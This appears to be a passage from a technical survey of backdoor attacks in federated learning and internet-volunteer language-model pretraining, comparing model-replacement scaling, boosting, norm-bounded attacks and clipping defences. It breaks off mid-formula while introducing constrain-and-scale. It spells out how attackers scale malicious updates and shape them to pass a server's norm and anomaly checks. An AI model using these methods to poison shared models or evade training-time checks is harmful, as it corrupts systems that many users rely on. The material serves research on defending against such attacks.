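# Planting backdoors through model updates in federated and volunteer training

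## Training one model from many participants' updates, and what a backdoor is

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without collecting the data in one place. Each party trains its own copy of the model and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The server combines these changes into a new shared model and sends it out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google developed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for use on phones, which hold messages and photographs that are good training data but that people would rather not upload. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, was one of the first products to use it, and *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) lists next-word prediction and autocorrection among its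 uses there.

The arrangement gives every party direct influence over the model's weights. A dishonest party can use that influence to plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour it chooses that appears only on certain inputs, while the model works normally on everything else. Since 2018 researchers have learned a good deal about when this succeeds, much of it from small image classifiers and next-word predictors. It is less clear how much of this applies to large language models that volunteers pretrain over the internet, although their training scheme descends directly from the federated one.

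### One round of federated averaging

Call each party that trains a copy a participant, and one full cycle of sending out, training and combining a round. At the start of round t the server holds the shared model G(t), which for present purposes is just a very long list of weights. It picks m of the n participants at random and sends them G(t). Participant i trains that copy on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent (many small steps, each of which reduces the model's error on a handful of examples), and ends up with a local model L_i. It then sends back the difference L_i − G(t), which is its update. The server sums the m updates, scales the sum and adds it to the old model. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the rule as

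G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G(t))

where the sum runs over the m selected participants and η, the global learning rate, sets how far the shared model moves. Put η = n/m and the factor in front becomes 1/m. The m copies of G(t) inside the sum then cancel the one outside, which leaves G(t+1) = (1/m) Σ L_i, the plain average of the local models.

The factor η/n is the weight of a single update, so it is worth seeing some real values. In the image experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, n was 100, m was 10 and η was 1. Each update counted for a hundredth, and the shared model moved only a tenth of the way towards the average of the ten local models. Their word-prediction experiment had about 80,000 participants, 100 of them per round, and η = 800. One update again counted for a hundredth, but this time a hundred of them made up a full average. Either way the averaging divides an attacker's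 contribution by 100. (The obvious reply is to multiply the update by 100 before sending it, and that is the attack known as model replacement.)

McMahan and colleagues weight each local model by the number of training examples behind it, so a heavy phone user influences the average more than a light one. They also tested whether averaging weights produces a usable model, by training two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network. Federated averaging meets this second condition because every participant starts each round from the same G(t).

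### Different data, and updates that nobody sees

Each phone holds what one person types and photographs, so local datasets differ in content and size. Researchers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) and unbalanced. Local models overfit to their owners' data and drift apart, but the server has to accept them because the reason for involving the phones is to learn from unusual data. This helps an attacker, since an update that looks odd may also come from an honest participant, such as someone who texts in two languages.

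Often the server cannot look at single updates anyway. Updates leak private data: a typical language model has some weights for each word in its vocabulary that change only if that word occurred in training, so the non-zero entries of an update amount to a list of the words its owner typed. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, describe a remedy. Each pair of participants agrees on a random vector, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. With three participants whose updates are a, b and c, the server receives a + r + s, b − r + u and c − s − u. Each message on its own looks like noise, and the three add up to a + b + c. (Most of the actual protocol deals with phones that drop out halfway and leave their masks uncancelled.)

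Secure aggregation protects users from a prying server. In all three threat models that Bonawitz and colleagues analyse, the users follow the rules and the server is the potential adversary. In a backdoor attack, the adversary is a user, and the protocol hides that user's update along with everyone else's. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that detecting a malicious update is provably impossible under secure aggregation unless the protocol itself includes the detection.

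That conclusion applies only to systems that use secure aggregation. The protocol's workload for the server grows with the square of the number of users, which, according to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), limits a group to hundreds of phones. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* treats secure aggregation as an optional addition to Gboard's training method. Gboard does use differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much one user's data can affect the trained model. Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that every production language model Gboard trains on user data now has this protection, in a system that relies on a trusted server.

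### The same rule in language-model pretraining

Conventional pretraining of a language model spreads the work over thousands of processors, which exchange gradients after every step. (A gradient gives, for each weight, the direction in which the error grows, so the optimiser steps the other way.) That much traffic needs very fast cables. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, cut it down by borrowing from federated learning. Each of k workers copies the shared weights θ(t−1) and trains alone for H steps, 500 in the main experiments, with AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models. It then computes θ(t−1) − θ_i(t), the old weights minus its new ones. This is an update with the sign reversed, and the usual name for it is a pseudo-gradient, because a second, "outer" optimiser takes the average of these differences and treats it as a gradient:

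Δ(t) = (1/k) Σ (θ(t−1) − θ_i(t))

With eight workers and a model of 150 million parameters, the method reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Ordinary training on the same amount of data, with an exchange at every step, reached 15.30 and required 500 times as much communication.

The link to federated averaging is a line of algebra. Let the outer optimiser be plain gradient descent with learning rate α. Then

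θ(t) = θ(t−1) − αΔ(t) = θ(t−1) + (α/k) Σ (θ_i(t) − θ(t−1))

which is the federated rule with θ in place of G and L, α/k in place of η/n, and every worker taking part in every round. Setting α = 1 gives the plain average. Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, had already rewritten federated averaging this way, and drew the consequence that a server could run any optimiser it liked on the pseudo-gradient. Some volunteer runs use the plain version: Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) pretrained with open participation over the internet, took plain outer steps on compressed pseudo-gradients, with α = 1 until late in the run.

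Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging did poorly and chose Nesterov momentum for the outer step. Momentum carries a decaying share of each round's pseudo-gradient into later rounds. If the share is μ, one pseudo-gradient eventually moves the weights by α/(1−μ) times its length, which is ten times α when μ is 0.9. This applies equally to honest and dishonest contributions and gives nobody a larger share of the total. But a worker who takes part once and leaves keeps moving the model for a while, which cannot happen under plain averaging. A smaller difference, which *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) points out, is that DiLoCo workers keep their optimiser's internal state between rounds, while standard federated methods reset it.

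The number of participants probably matters more than either. With eight workers, each supplies an eighth of every average, compared with a hundredth in the federated experiments above. When the training data is public web text, the privacy argument for hiding individual updates mostly no longer applies.

### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor has a trigger, which is some feature that an input may or may not have, and a target, which is the output the attacker wants. A backdoored model gives the target on inputs that have the trigger. On other inputs it does about as well as the model that honest training would have produced. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, call these two properties effectiveness and imperceptibility. The definition also requires that somebody chose the trigger and the target and interfered with training to connect them. The example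 of the green cars below depends on this requirement.

Triggers come in two main kinds. A pixel-pattern trigger is a mark that the attacker adds to the digital image, such as a small red square in a corner. A semantic trigger is a feature of the scene or sentence itself, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used semantic triggers to make an image classifier label green cars as birds and a word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The attacker doesn't have to be present when the backdoor fires, because any user who submits a photo of a green car will set it off. An attacker who wants to control the timing can instead choose a feature that rarely appears otherwise, such as an unusual hat.

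Backdoor attacks get confused with several other attacks, including those meant only to ruin the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls these availability poisoning and notes that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal them, since accuracy falls overall. A backdoor attacker, by contrast, needs the model to perform well so that it will be deployed.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a normally trained model gets it wrong. The attacker changes the input after training and leaves the model's weights alone. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that adversarial examples exploit the boundaries between a model's classes, while backdoors shift those boundaries. Interfering in training can give an attacker advantages that altering the input alone does not. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) contains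 constructions in which only the holder of a secret key can set off the backdoor, and in which the necessary change to the input is far smaller than a natural adversarial example requires. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call pixel-pattern backdoors "strictly weaker" than adversarial examples because the attacker must interfere both in training and at test time to get the same result, but this judgment leaves out those advantages.

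Poisoned training data is harder to distinguish from poisoned updates, because it can also plant a backdoor. The first backdoor attack on image classifiers, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017, added marked, mislabelled pictures to the training set. Someone who poisons data can change the model only through honest training on that data, whereas a dishonest participant in federated learning can send any list of numbers as an update. That includes any update that poisoned data would have produced, which is why *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) treats data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning. In the word-prediction experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 8 dishonest participants out of 80,000 achieved a mean backdoor accuracy of 50% by manipulating their updates. With poisoned data and honest training, the same result took at least 50 times as many participants. The paper's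 introduction gives the number as 400, while its results section gives it as 2.5% of participants, which would be 2,000.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

Most later papers use some version of the threat model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues set out. The attacker fully controls one or a few participants, perhaps through malware on some phones. It chooses their training data and how they train, including the number of passes over the data and the learning rate. It can edit the resulting weights directly before sending them in, and it can change its approach from one round to the next. It also knows the current shared model, because the server sends it a copy.

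The attacker cannot control how the server combines updates, and it cannot alter honest participants' data or training. It also cannot choose when the server selects it, although controlling more participants improves its chances of selection. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker controls less than 1% of the devices and that each of these can take part only a limited number of times.

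This is possible because the server doesn't check how a participant produced its update. When the participants are phones, the server could hardly check this without seeing their private data.

### Measuring a backdoor

Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. Backdoor accuracy, or attack success rate, is the share of triggered test inputs for which the model gives the attacker's target output. A successful attack raises backdoor accuracy while leaving main-task accuracy unchanged.

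Backdoor accuracy and main-task accuracy both need a baseline. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried a pixel-pattern trigger with "bird" as the target, plain data poisoning reached a backdoor accuracy of 10%, which is a complete failure because a tenth of the test images were birds to begin with. In next-word prediction, even a good model guesses only about one word in five correctly, so a backdoor that works every time is far more reliable than the model's other predictions.

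The meaning of a backdoor score also depends on the images in the triggered test set. In the green-car experiment, the set was 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs, which the experimenters had held back from the 30 photographs of green cars in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. A score near 100% on that set shows that the backdoor survives rotation and cropping, but it is weaker evidence that the backdoor works on green cars in general.

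After the attacker leaves, honest participants keep training and the backdoor tends to fade. Bagdasaryan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if backdoor accuracy was high for even one round. To compare durability, Zhang and colleagues introduced lifespan, the number of rounds after the attacker leaves for which backdoor accuracy stays above a threshold, 50% by default. Their written definition ends the count at the first drop below the threshold, but their formula ends it at the last round above the threshold. If accuracy in the five rounds after the attacker leaves is 90, 70, 40, 60 and 30%, the lifespan is two rounds by the written definition and four by the formula. Accuracy can dip and recover like this in practice, as it did after the attack in the 2018 image experiments.

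Papers differ in when they start counting a backdoor's lifespan. *Chameleon* (2023) follows Zhang and colleagues and counts from when the attacker finishes, while *SDBA* (2024) counts from when the attacker begins. If an attacker is active for 40 rounds and the backdoor survives another 20, its lifespan is about 20 rounds by the first definition and 60 by the second. Lifespans from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if their counts start at the same point.

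### The green cars again

Suppose a classifier labels every green car as a bird because its training data contained too few green cars for it to learn otherwise. Does it have a backdoor, even though nobody attacked it?

Suppose a model labels every green car a bird, though nobody intended it to. With green paint as the trigger and "bird" as the target, its backdoor accuracy is 100%. Its main-task accuracy barely drops, because green cars make up less than 0.1% of CIFAR-10. The model therefore meets the conditions of effectiveness and imperceptibility. It still isn't backdoored, because a backdoor also requires that somebody chose this behavior and interfered with training to cause it. That condition concerns the model's history and can't be settled from the weights alone, since an attacker could have produced the same ones.

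Khaddaj and colleagues show that classifiers can have backdoor-like weaknesses that nobody planted. Pasting a tennis ball into a photograph pushes a classifier trained on ImageNet, another standard image collection, towards the answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images pushes a classifier towards "deer". They argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data, so every detection method relies on such an assumption, stated or not.

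The pattern of mistakes can still provide evidence of a backdoor. A model that has merely seen too few green cars would probably mistake some for trucks and others for frogs, so it would be suspicious if every mistake were "bird". A comparison model helps more. In the 2018 experiment, only the attacker had pictures of green cars, yet a single round of ordinary data poisoning failed to make the model label them as birds. The manipulated update succeeded, so the rarity of green cars wasn't enough to explain the error.

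A participant who mislabels a few photographs of green cars by accident may send much the same update as one who does it on purpose. Intent matters to a server that has to decide whom to exclude, but not to someone who only wants a classifier that recognises green cars, because the fault and the repair are the same either way.

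## Scaling an update so that it survives averaging, and limiting update size in reply

The simplest way to attack a federated model is to mislabel some training data, train on it as usual and submit the resulting update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this the naive approach. It achieves almost nothing for a lone attacker, because the server averages the attacker's update with many honest ones, and the next rounds of honest training remove most of what is left.

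Poisoning one participant's training data can fail completely in federated training. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 60,000 small pictures of clothes and shoes, with ten participants, all active in every round. To make the model call a particular sandal a sneaker, one participant added 1,000 copies of that picture, labelled as a sneaker, to its training data. The shared model still called it a sandal. When a single party trains a network on all the data, around 50 poisoned examples can be enough for such an attack.

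Averaging weakens the attack by more than the tenfold division suggests. A classifier outputs the label with the highest score, so a change that moves "sneaker" only a tenth of the way to overtaking "sandal" leaves the output label the same. In the next round, the nine honest participants train on correctly labelled sandals again, and their updates counteract the attacker's shift.

Averaging dilutes a malicious update enough to protect the model only while attackers are scarce. In an experiment in *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), one participant in 20 planted a pixel-pattern backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier with a standard data-poisoning attack. But one in 20 is a lot of people on a phone network, and an attacker with a much smaller share needs to increase its update's effect on the average.

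### Replacing the model in one round

Model replacement, the method that Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced, follows from the averaging rule. Suppose the attacker has trained a copy X of the shared model that does the ordinary task well and also contains the backdoor. It would like the next shared model to be X. Write U for the update it sends, and H for the sum of the honest updates in the same round. The rule gives

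G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n)(U + H)

Setting G(t+1) = X and solving for U gives

U = (n/η)(X − G(t)) − H

The attacker knows X and G(t), but it can't know H, because the honest participants are training at the same moment. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore assume that H is close to zero. When the shared model has nearly converged, there is little left that all participants need to learn, and their updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of their own data. These point in different directions and largely cancel. What remains is

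U ≈ γ(X − G(t)), with γ = n/η

So the attacker trains a backdoored model, takes the difference from the shared model and multiplies it by γ.

Putting this back into the rule gives a new shared model of X + (η/n)H, which is the backdoored model plus the step that the honest participants would have taken anyway. If the assumption fails and H isn't zero, the attack misses by that step, which is small late in a run but large enough early on to overwrite the backdoor.

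In both of the 2018 tasks, the scaling factor γ = n/η was 100, the number by which averaging divided each update: 100/1 for images and 80,000/800 for words. The formula doesn't include m, the number of participants per round, but if the server takes a full average, η = n/m and so γ = m. With a full average of ten local models, the image attacker would have needed a factor of only 10. The lower learning rate in that experiment slowed honest participants and attackers alike, and meant the attacker had to send an update ten times as large as a full average would have required.

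If the server weights updates by the number of training examples behind them, the scaling factor becomes the total number of examples in the round, divided by η times the attacker's own number. A participant can then gain influence without scaling its update, by claiming to have more data than it has. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *BackFed*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, that giving every participant the same weight prevents this.

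A factor below n/η moves the shared model only part of the way to X. If honest updates cancel, using γ = 50 instead of 100 leaves it halfway between G(t) and X, which can still be enough to transfer most of the backdoor. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues varied γ in the word-prediction task, backdoor accuracy was already high at smaller values and reached 100% at γ = 100. Lower factors also made the update smaller, and the submitted model did better on the main task. Factors well above 100 did not reduce the shared model's main-task accuracy, so an attacker who can only guess n and η has room for error.

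Scaling helps an attacker much less when they already control a large share of the participants. In *Curse or Redemption?*, Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021) multiplied malicious updates by 5 and by 10 in experiments where attackers typically made up half of each round. Attack success rose only slightly, and accuracy fell. Based on the formula, a likely reason is that these attackers already supplied half of the average without scaling, so multiplying their updates by 5 would move the model well past their target.

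### The 2018 experiments

For the image task, Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 participants. The model was a small version of ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 2.7 million weights. The attacker had 640 ordinary images, like the other participants, plus 27 photographs of green cars labelled as birds. It put 20 backdoor images in every batch of 64 so that the model would learn to distinguish green cars from other things. It made six passes over its data, while honest participants made two. It also used a lower learning rate to keep its model X close to the global model G(t), because it would later multiply the difference between them by 100. The researchers repeated the experiment with cars that had racing stripes and cars parked in front of striped walls.

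The word-prediction task treated 83,293 Reddit users as participants, with an average of 247 posts each. The model was a recurrent network with 10 million weights. The attacker took ordinary text, replaced the end of each training sequence with the trigger sentence, and counted only the model's error on the final word, so the rest of the model's behaviour was unlikely to change much.

In the single-round test, the attacker took part once, after five clean rounds, and honest training continued for another 95 rounds. Backdoor accuracy immediately jumped to almost 100%, then declined gradually. The attack did not affect main-task accuracy. The attacker could also plant ten trigger sentences at once. The model completed each as intended at least 90% of the time, and main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%.

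In a second set of tests, the attacker controlled a fixed share of all participants, and backdoor accuracy was averaged over 100 rounds. In the image tests, model replacement with 1% of participants did as well as data poisoning with 20%. In the word tests, model replacement needed only 8 participants, or 0.01% of the total, to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, while data poisoning needed 2.5%.

Model replacement therefore needs 20 times fewer malicious participants in the image task and 250 times fewer in the word task. At least part of the difference probably comes from the size of the rounds. A poisoned but unscaled update is averaged with 99 others in the word task and only 9 in the image task, whereas model replacement compensates for the averaging in both. In the word task, an attacker who controls 0.01% of participants, with 100 selected per round, can expect to take part in only about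 one round in 100.

The attack was easier in the image experiment because no other participant had pictures of green cars. The experimenters report that the attack still works when honest participants have similar pictures, but that the model loses the backdoor sooner.

### Boosting only the malicious part

Bhagoji and colleagues published a closely related attack a few months later, and describe the two as independent. Their attacker trains only on the examples it wants the model to get wrong, which gives an update δ, and sends λδ. If the server gives that update a weight α in the average, then λ = 1/α undoes the weighting. With ten equal participants λ is 10, the same number that γ = n/η gives for a plain average. They call this explicit boosting. They also tried leaving out the multiplication and letting the optimiser find a large enough update. This worked badly, taking about 2,000 training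 steps per round and producing the wrong label in only 4 rounds out of 10.

Boosting succeeded where the 1,000 copies of the sandal had failed. The shared model gave the sandal picture a 0.63 probability of being a sneaker in round 2 and 0.99 in round 4, and it still learned to classify other clothes well. This attack has a narrower goal than the green-car attack, because its trigger is one particular picture, or ten in a variant. The boosted attack also worked on a second dataset, where the model predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000, but it lowered general accuracy from 84.8% to about 80%.

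A server that tested each update separately would have caught this attacker. Training only on one mislabelled picture of a sandal made the attacker's model bad at classifying everything else, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures was always more than ten percentage points below the shared model's.

Bhagoji and colleagues address that problem with alternating minimisation. The attacker takes a training step towards the wrong label and multiplies that step by λ. It then takes several steps, ten in the main experiment, that improve accuracy on its correctly labelled data and keep its update close to the average honest update from the previous round. It then repeats the cycle. Separating the two kinds of step lets the attacker spend more effort on the harder goal and boost only the malicious part of the update.

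The resulting models were about as accurate as the shared model, and their distances from honest updates overlapped with the distances among honest updates. On the census data, main-task accuracy stayed at 84%, and the model gave the wrong answer with a confidence of about 0.7. Making the attack harder to detect delayed it somewhat in the sandal experiment, though the paper is inconsistent about how much. The text describes high confidence from round 2, but the results table lists 0.17 in round 2, 0.34 in round 3 and 0.88 in round 4.

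### Does boosting make the backdoor fade?

The two groups criticise each other's methods. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe boosting as a higher learning rate on the backdoor examples. They argue that this causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses one task as it learns another, and that the attacker therefore has to take part in every round to maintain the backdoor. They recommend lowering the attacker's learning rate instead. Bhagoji and colleagues object that model replacement multiplies the entire update, including the part that serves the ordinary task, and that it doesn't work until the shared model has converged.

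This disagreement is partly about terminology. In both explicit boosting and model replacement, the attacker multiplies a finished update by a constant. The term "higher learning rate" fits alternating minimisation better, because there the attacker does the multiplication during training.

The most useful evidence on fading is in an appendix by Bhagoji and colleagues, who used 100 participants and drew ten at random each round. The backdoor was missing in some of the rounds that had only honest participants, but it was present at the end of training. The attacker therefore didn't need to be in every round to backdoor the final model, though the backdoor could disappear as soon as the attacker was absent. By comparison, one of the weaker word backdoors in the 2018 experiments stayed effective for more than 20 rounds after a single appearance by the attacker.

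This favours Bagdasaryan and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show that boosting made the backdoor fade sooner. Bhagoji and colleagues attacked from the start of training, when the shared model changes fastest. Their honest participants also had dozens of correctly labelled images of sandals each, whereas only the attacker had images of green cars in the experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Either difference could make a backdoor fade sooner, with or without boosting. Neither paper contains a fair test, which would run both methods on the same task at the same stage of training.

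### Clipping, and what it leaves to the attacker

Multiplying an update by 100 makes it 100 times as long, which gives the server something to measure. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, start from the plainest possible defence: ignore any update whose norm exceeds some threshold M. An attacker who knows M will stay just below it. Against such an attacker, the server may as well accept every update and shorten the long ones, which is clipping:

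clipped update = Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M)

An update Δ with a norm below M passes through unchanged. A longer one keeps its direction and comes out with a norm of exactly M. Under the averaging rule, no participant can then move the shared model by more than (η/n)M in one round, or M/m if the server takes a full average. (Under secure aggregation, participants would have to prove cryptographically that their updates are short enough, and Sun and colleagues describe doing this efficiently as an open research problem.)

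For example, ten participants each send an update for a single weight, and the weight changes by the plain average of those updates. The backdoor needs the weight to rise by 0.3, and the nine honest updates add up to zero. Without clipping, the attacker can achieve this with a single update of 3.0, since 3.0/10 = 0.3. Clipping each update to 0.5 limits the attacker to moving the weight by 0.05 per round, so the attack takes six rounds, provided that nothing reverses the change in between.

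Honest training usually undoes some of the shift. Suppose it removes a tenth of the accumulated shift each round, before the attacker adds another 0.05. The shift goes 0.05, 0.095, 0.136 and so on, and passes the 0.3 needed for the backdoor in the ninth round. If honest training removes a fifth instead, the shift levels off at 0.25, where each round removes as much as the attacker adds, and the backdoor never appears. How often the attacker takes part also matters. If it participates only in every tenth round, removing a tenth of the shift each round is enough to keep it below 0.08.

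Clipping limits how far an attacker can move the model in a single round, so honest participants' updates can counteract the backdoor. Whether the backdoor succeeds depends on the clipping bound, the share of attackers, and whether honest data contradicts it at all.

Attackers can adapt to a bound in at least two ways. Train-and-scale, from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, is the simpler one. The attacker trains the backdoored model X to convergence without any restriction and then scales the difference so that its norm equals the bound S, by setting γ = S/‖X − G(t)‖. Several attackers in the same round can divide the work, with each staying under the limit. In the word task, five attackers among 100 participants sent updates of ordinary size and together reached 50% backdoor accuracy. (A more elaborate method, constrain-and-scale, builds the evasion of a server's checks into training itself.)

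The norm-bounded attack of Sun and colleagues applies the server's limit on update size, M, during training. If the attacker plans to multiply its update by β, it must keep its model within M/β of the shared one. After each stretch of training, it pulls the weights back within that distance if they have moved too far, a technique known as projected gradient descent. The server will then not clip the scaled update. The attacker therefore searches only for backdoors that fit within the limit, whereas train-and-scale may find one outside it and then move the model only part of the way there.

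### How well clipping and noise worked

Sun and colleagues tested their attack on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 3,383 people with about 100 images each. The server drew 30 people per round. The attacker tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. The main test targeted 30 writers, whose 7s made up about 300 images. Unlike in the earlier experiments, honest participants could have correctly labelled examples of the targeted 7s.

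They tested bounds of 3, 5 and 10 with one attacker in every round, equivalent to 3.3% of all participants. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2, so even a bound of 3 left nearly all of them unchanged. With 30 participants per round, that bound limits the attacker to moving the shared model by about 0.1. This stopped the attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy.

A bound of 5 was too loose to stop the attack. Sun and colleagues then added a little random noise to every coordinate of the model, which weakened the attack further with little loss of accuracy. The idea comes from differential privacy. Once no single update can move the model far, a little noise is enough to obscure the effect of any one update. They used much less noise than a real privacy guarantee would require. The exact amount is unclear because the paper gives 0.025 as a variance in one place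 and as a standard deviation in another, which are considerably different noise levels.

The share of attackers also mattered a great deal. The backdoor did much worse with one attacker in every tenth round, or 0.33% of participants, than with one in every round. Sun and colleagues conclude that attacks weaken once the share falls below 1%. The backdoor also became harder to plant as the attacker added more writers to its list.

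The paper includes two reservations about these results. First, it gives no rule for choosing the bound or the amount of noise, and a server that doesn't know what it is defending against can't tune them by measuring backdoor accuracy. Second, the norm-bounded attack may not be the best one under a given bound, particularly for an attacker who knows they can take part in several rounds and plans for it.

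Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tested a similar defence on their word predictor and found it less effective. They used participant-level differential privacy, which combines clipping with added noise, and had 1,000 participants per round. The attacker knew the clipping bound, since the server sends it to everyone, and used train-and-scale to stay within it. The attack remained effective when at least 5% of the participants in a round, or 50, were attackers. Some trigger sentences worked much better than others. At a bound of 15, five of the ten sentences were ruled out because their backdoored models exceeded it. Bounds low enough and noise strong enough to defeat the attack altogether also seriously reduced main-task accuracy.

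Both papers find that clipping makes the attacker's job harder, but they disagree about whether it hurts the model's performance. Their different tasks probably explain much of the disagreement, because a small digit classifier may tolerate a tight bound that a predictor with a vocabulary of 50,000 words does not. With clipping, 5% of participants was enough to plant a backdoor in a single round, whereas the same network without clipping needed one participant. An attacker with fewer participants could spread the work over many rounds, which this experiment didn't test.

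A more recent study, *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested seven targeted attacks, most of them backdoors, against 17 defences, and its results are discouraging for clipping as a general defence. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the attacks had an average success rate of 76.7% under plain averaging and 75.6% under clipping. But every participant joined every round, so honest training never had a chance to repair the model while the attackers were absent. Several of the attacks also rely on poisoned data without scaling, and their updates may be too small for clipping to affect. Averaged over all defences, ordinary data poisoning with a pixel pattern reached 73.3% on MNIST, ahead of model replacement at 58.4% and alternating minimisation at 43.0%. *SoK* attributes this to the more sophisticated attacks having settings that need adjusting for each dataset. Dilution was probably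 also a much smaller obstacle than it is for an attacker who appears once in 100 rounds.

Clipping may be more useful when combined with fine-tuning. *Hammer and Anvil* distinguishes between strongly inserted backdoors, which involve large deviations from honest updates, and weakly inserted ones. Limiting the size of each update blocks the strong kind, and the server can remove the weak kind by fine-tuning the finished model on a small set of clean data. With 2,000 clean examples, fine-tuning removed a backdoor planted by one participant in 20. However, the server needs clean data of its own, which can be a problem when federated learning is used to keep data private.

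### How large a share is realistic?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that most of this literature assumes unrealistic attackers. Research on attacks often assumes that up to 25% of participants are malicious, which would mean 250 million phones for a keyboard with a billion installations. They put the realistic share at no more than 0.1% for attackers who can only poison data and no more than 0.01% for those who can edit updates. The second figure is lower because editing updates requires breaking into the device.

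The reasoning is mostly about cost. An attacker would have to buy phones at around $25 each and take control of their software, or else rent or build an undetected botnet. The attacker would also need engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. Anyone with such resources could steal passwords or commit bank fraud instead. An insider who controlled a tenth of all devices would probably control the server as well.

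Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated attacks at these shares with up to 34,000 participants. In the handwritten-character task, an attacker share of 0.01% means three or four devices, and a server that picks 50 participants per round picks one of those devices in about one round out of 200. The damage under plain averaging was modest, though the paper gives conflicting figures for the drop in accuracy, ten percentage points in its introduction and about two in its results section. With clipping, even attackers controlling 1% of participants lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on all three datasets. More complicated forms of robust aggregation did no better and required far more computation on the server.

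Shejwalkar and colleagues provide good evidence that simple defences suffice against the attacks they studied, which were untargeted, meaning that they try to lower accuracy on everything. They chose untargeted attacks because these affect all users, can go unnoticed for a long time and are harder to carry out. That last reason weakens the case for extending the result to backdoors. An untargeted attacker has to damage abilities that every honest participant repairs in every round, whereas a backdoor attacker changes the model's response to a few inputs, which honest data may barely cover. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, although it has no effect as an untargeted attack even on an unprotected system.

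A small share of compromised participants doesn't rule out a backdoor either. Shejwalkar and colleagues accept 0.01% as a realistic share, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 50% backdoor accuracy on Reddit with that share under plain averaging. Compromised participants are rarely selected when they are so few, but this offers little protection against an attack that needs only one round. A limit on update size is needed to force the attacker to continue over many rounds, where rare selection is a good protection.

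With such a limit, the case for simple defences is fairly strong on phones, where attackers are few and the server rarely selects them. For small groups of organisations, such as banks or hospitals, Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss the threat of manipulated updates without testing it, because the participants have signed contracts and run professionally maintained systems. The best evidence that clipping stops backdoors, from Sun and colleagues, comes from a setting where honest participants had correctly labelled 7s, which helped counteract the backdoor. If nobody else has data that contradicts the backdoor, this correction is much weaker, and a patient attacker can make more progress under the same limit.

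## Updates that stay within normal statistics

Clipping limits only the length of an update. A server that can see individual updates can also reject those that look unusual. It has no correct update to compare them with, so it can only compare them with each other. An attacker whose backdoored update stays within the normal variation among honest participants' updates will pass this check, and that variation is large in federated learning.

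### What a normal update looks like

Most proposed checks use one of four measurements: the update's norm, its direction, its distance from the other updates, or the resulting model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. An update is normal by one of these measures if its value falls within the range of values from honest participants' updates.

The accuracy of honest participants' models can vary widely. Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran 100 rounds of honest training on their image task, starting from a shared model with 91% accuracy. At least once, 28 of the 100 participants sent in a model with 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. These participants had too few pictures of some classes, and a high learning rate made this worse. A server that banned everyone who sent such a model would lose more than a quarter of its participants, all of them honest.

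Direction is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In the same experiments, honest updates were almost exactly at right angles to each other, and so was the attacker's update to the honest ones. Multiplying an update by 100 doesn't change its direction, so the attacker's update couldn't be picked out by comparing the directions of updates.

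Comparing each participant's whole model with the previous shared model works better. Suppose the shared model is a vector of length 10 and an update of length 0.1 is perpendicular to it. The cosine between the old and new models is 0.99995. If the attacker multiplies the update by 100, the cosine drops to 0.71, which is easy to spot.

### Training against the detector

Constrain-and-scale is Bagdasaryan and colleagues' answer to such checks. The attacker adds the detector to its own training objective:

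L_model = α·L_class + (1 − α)·L_ano

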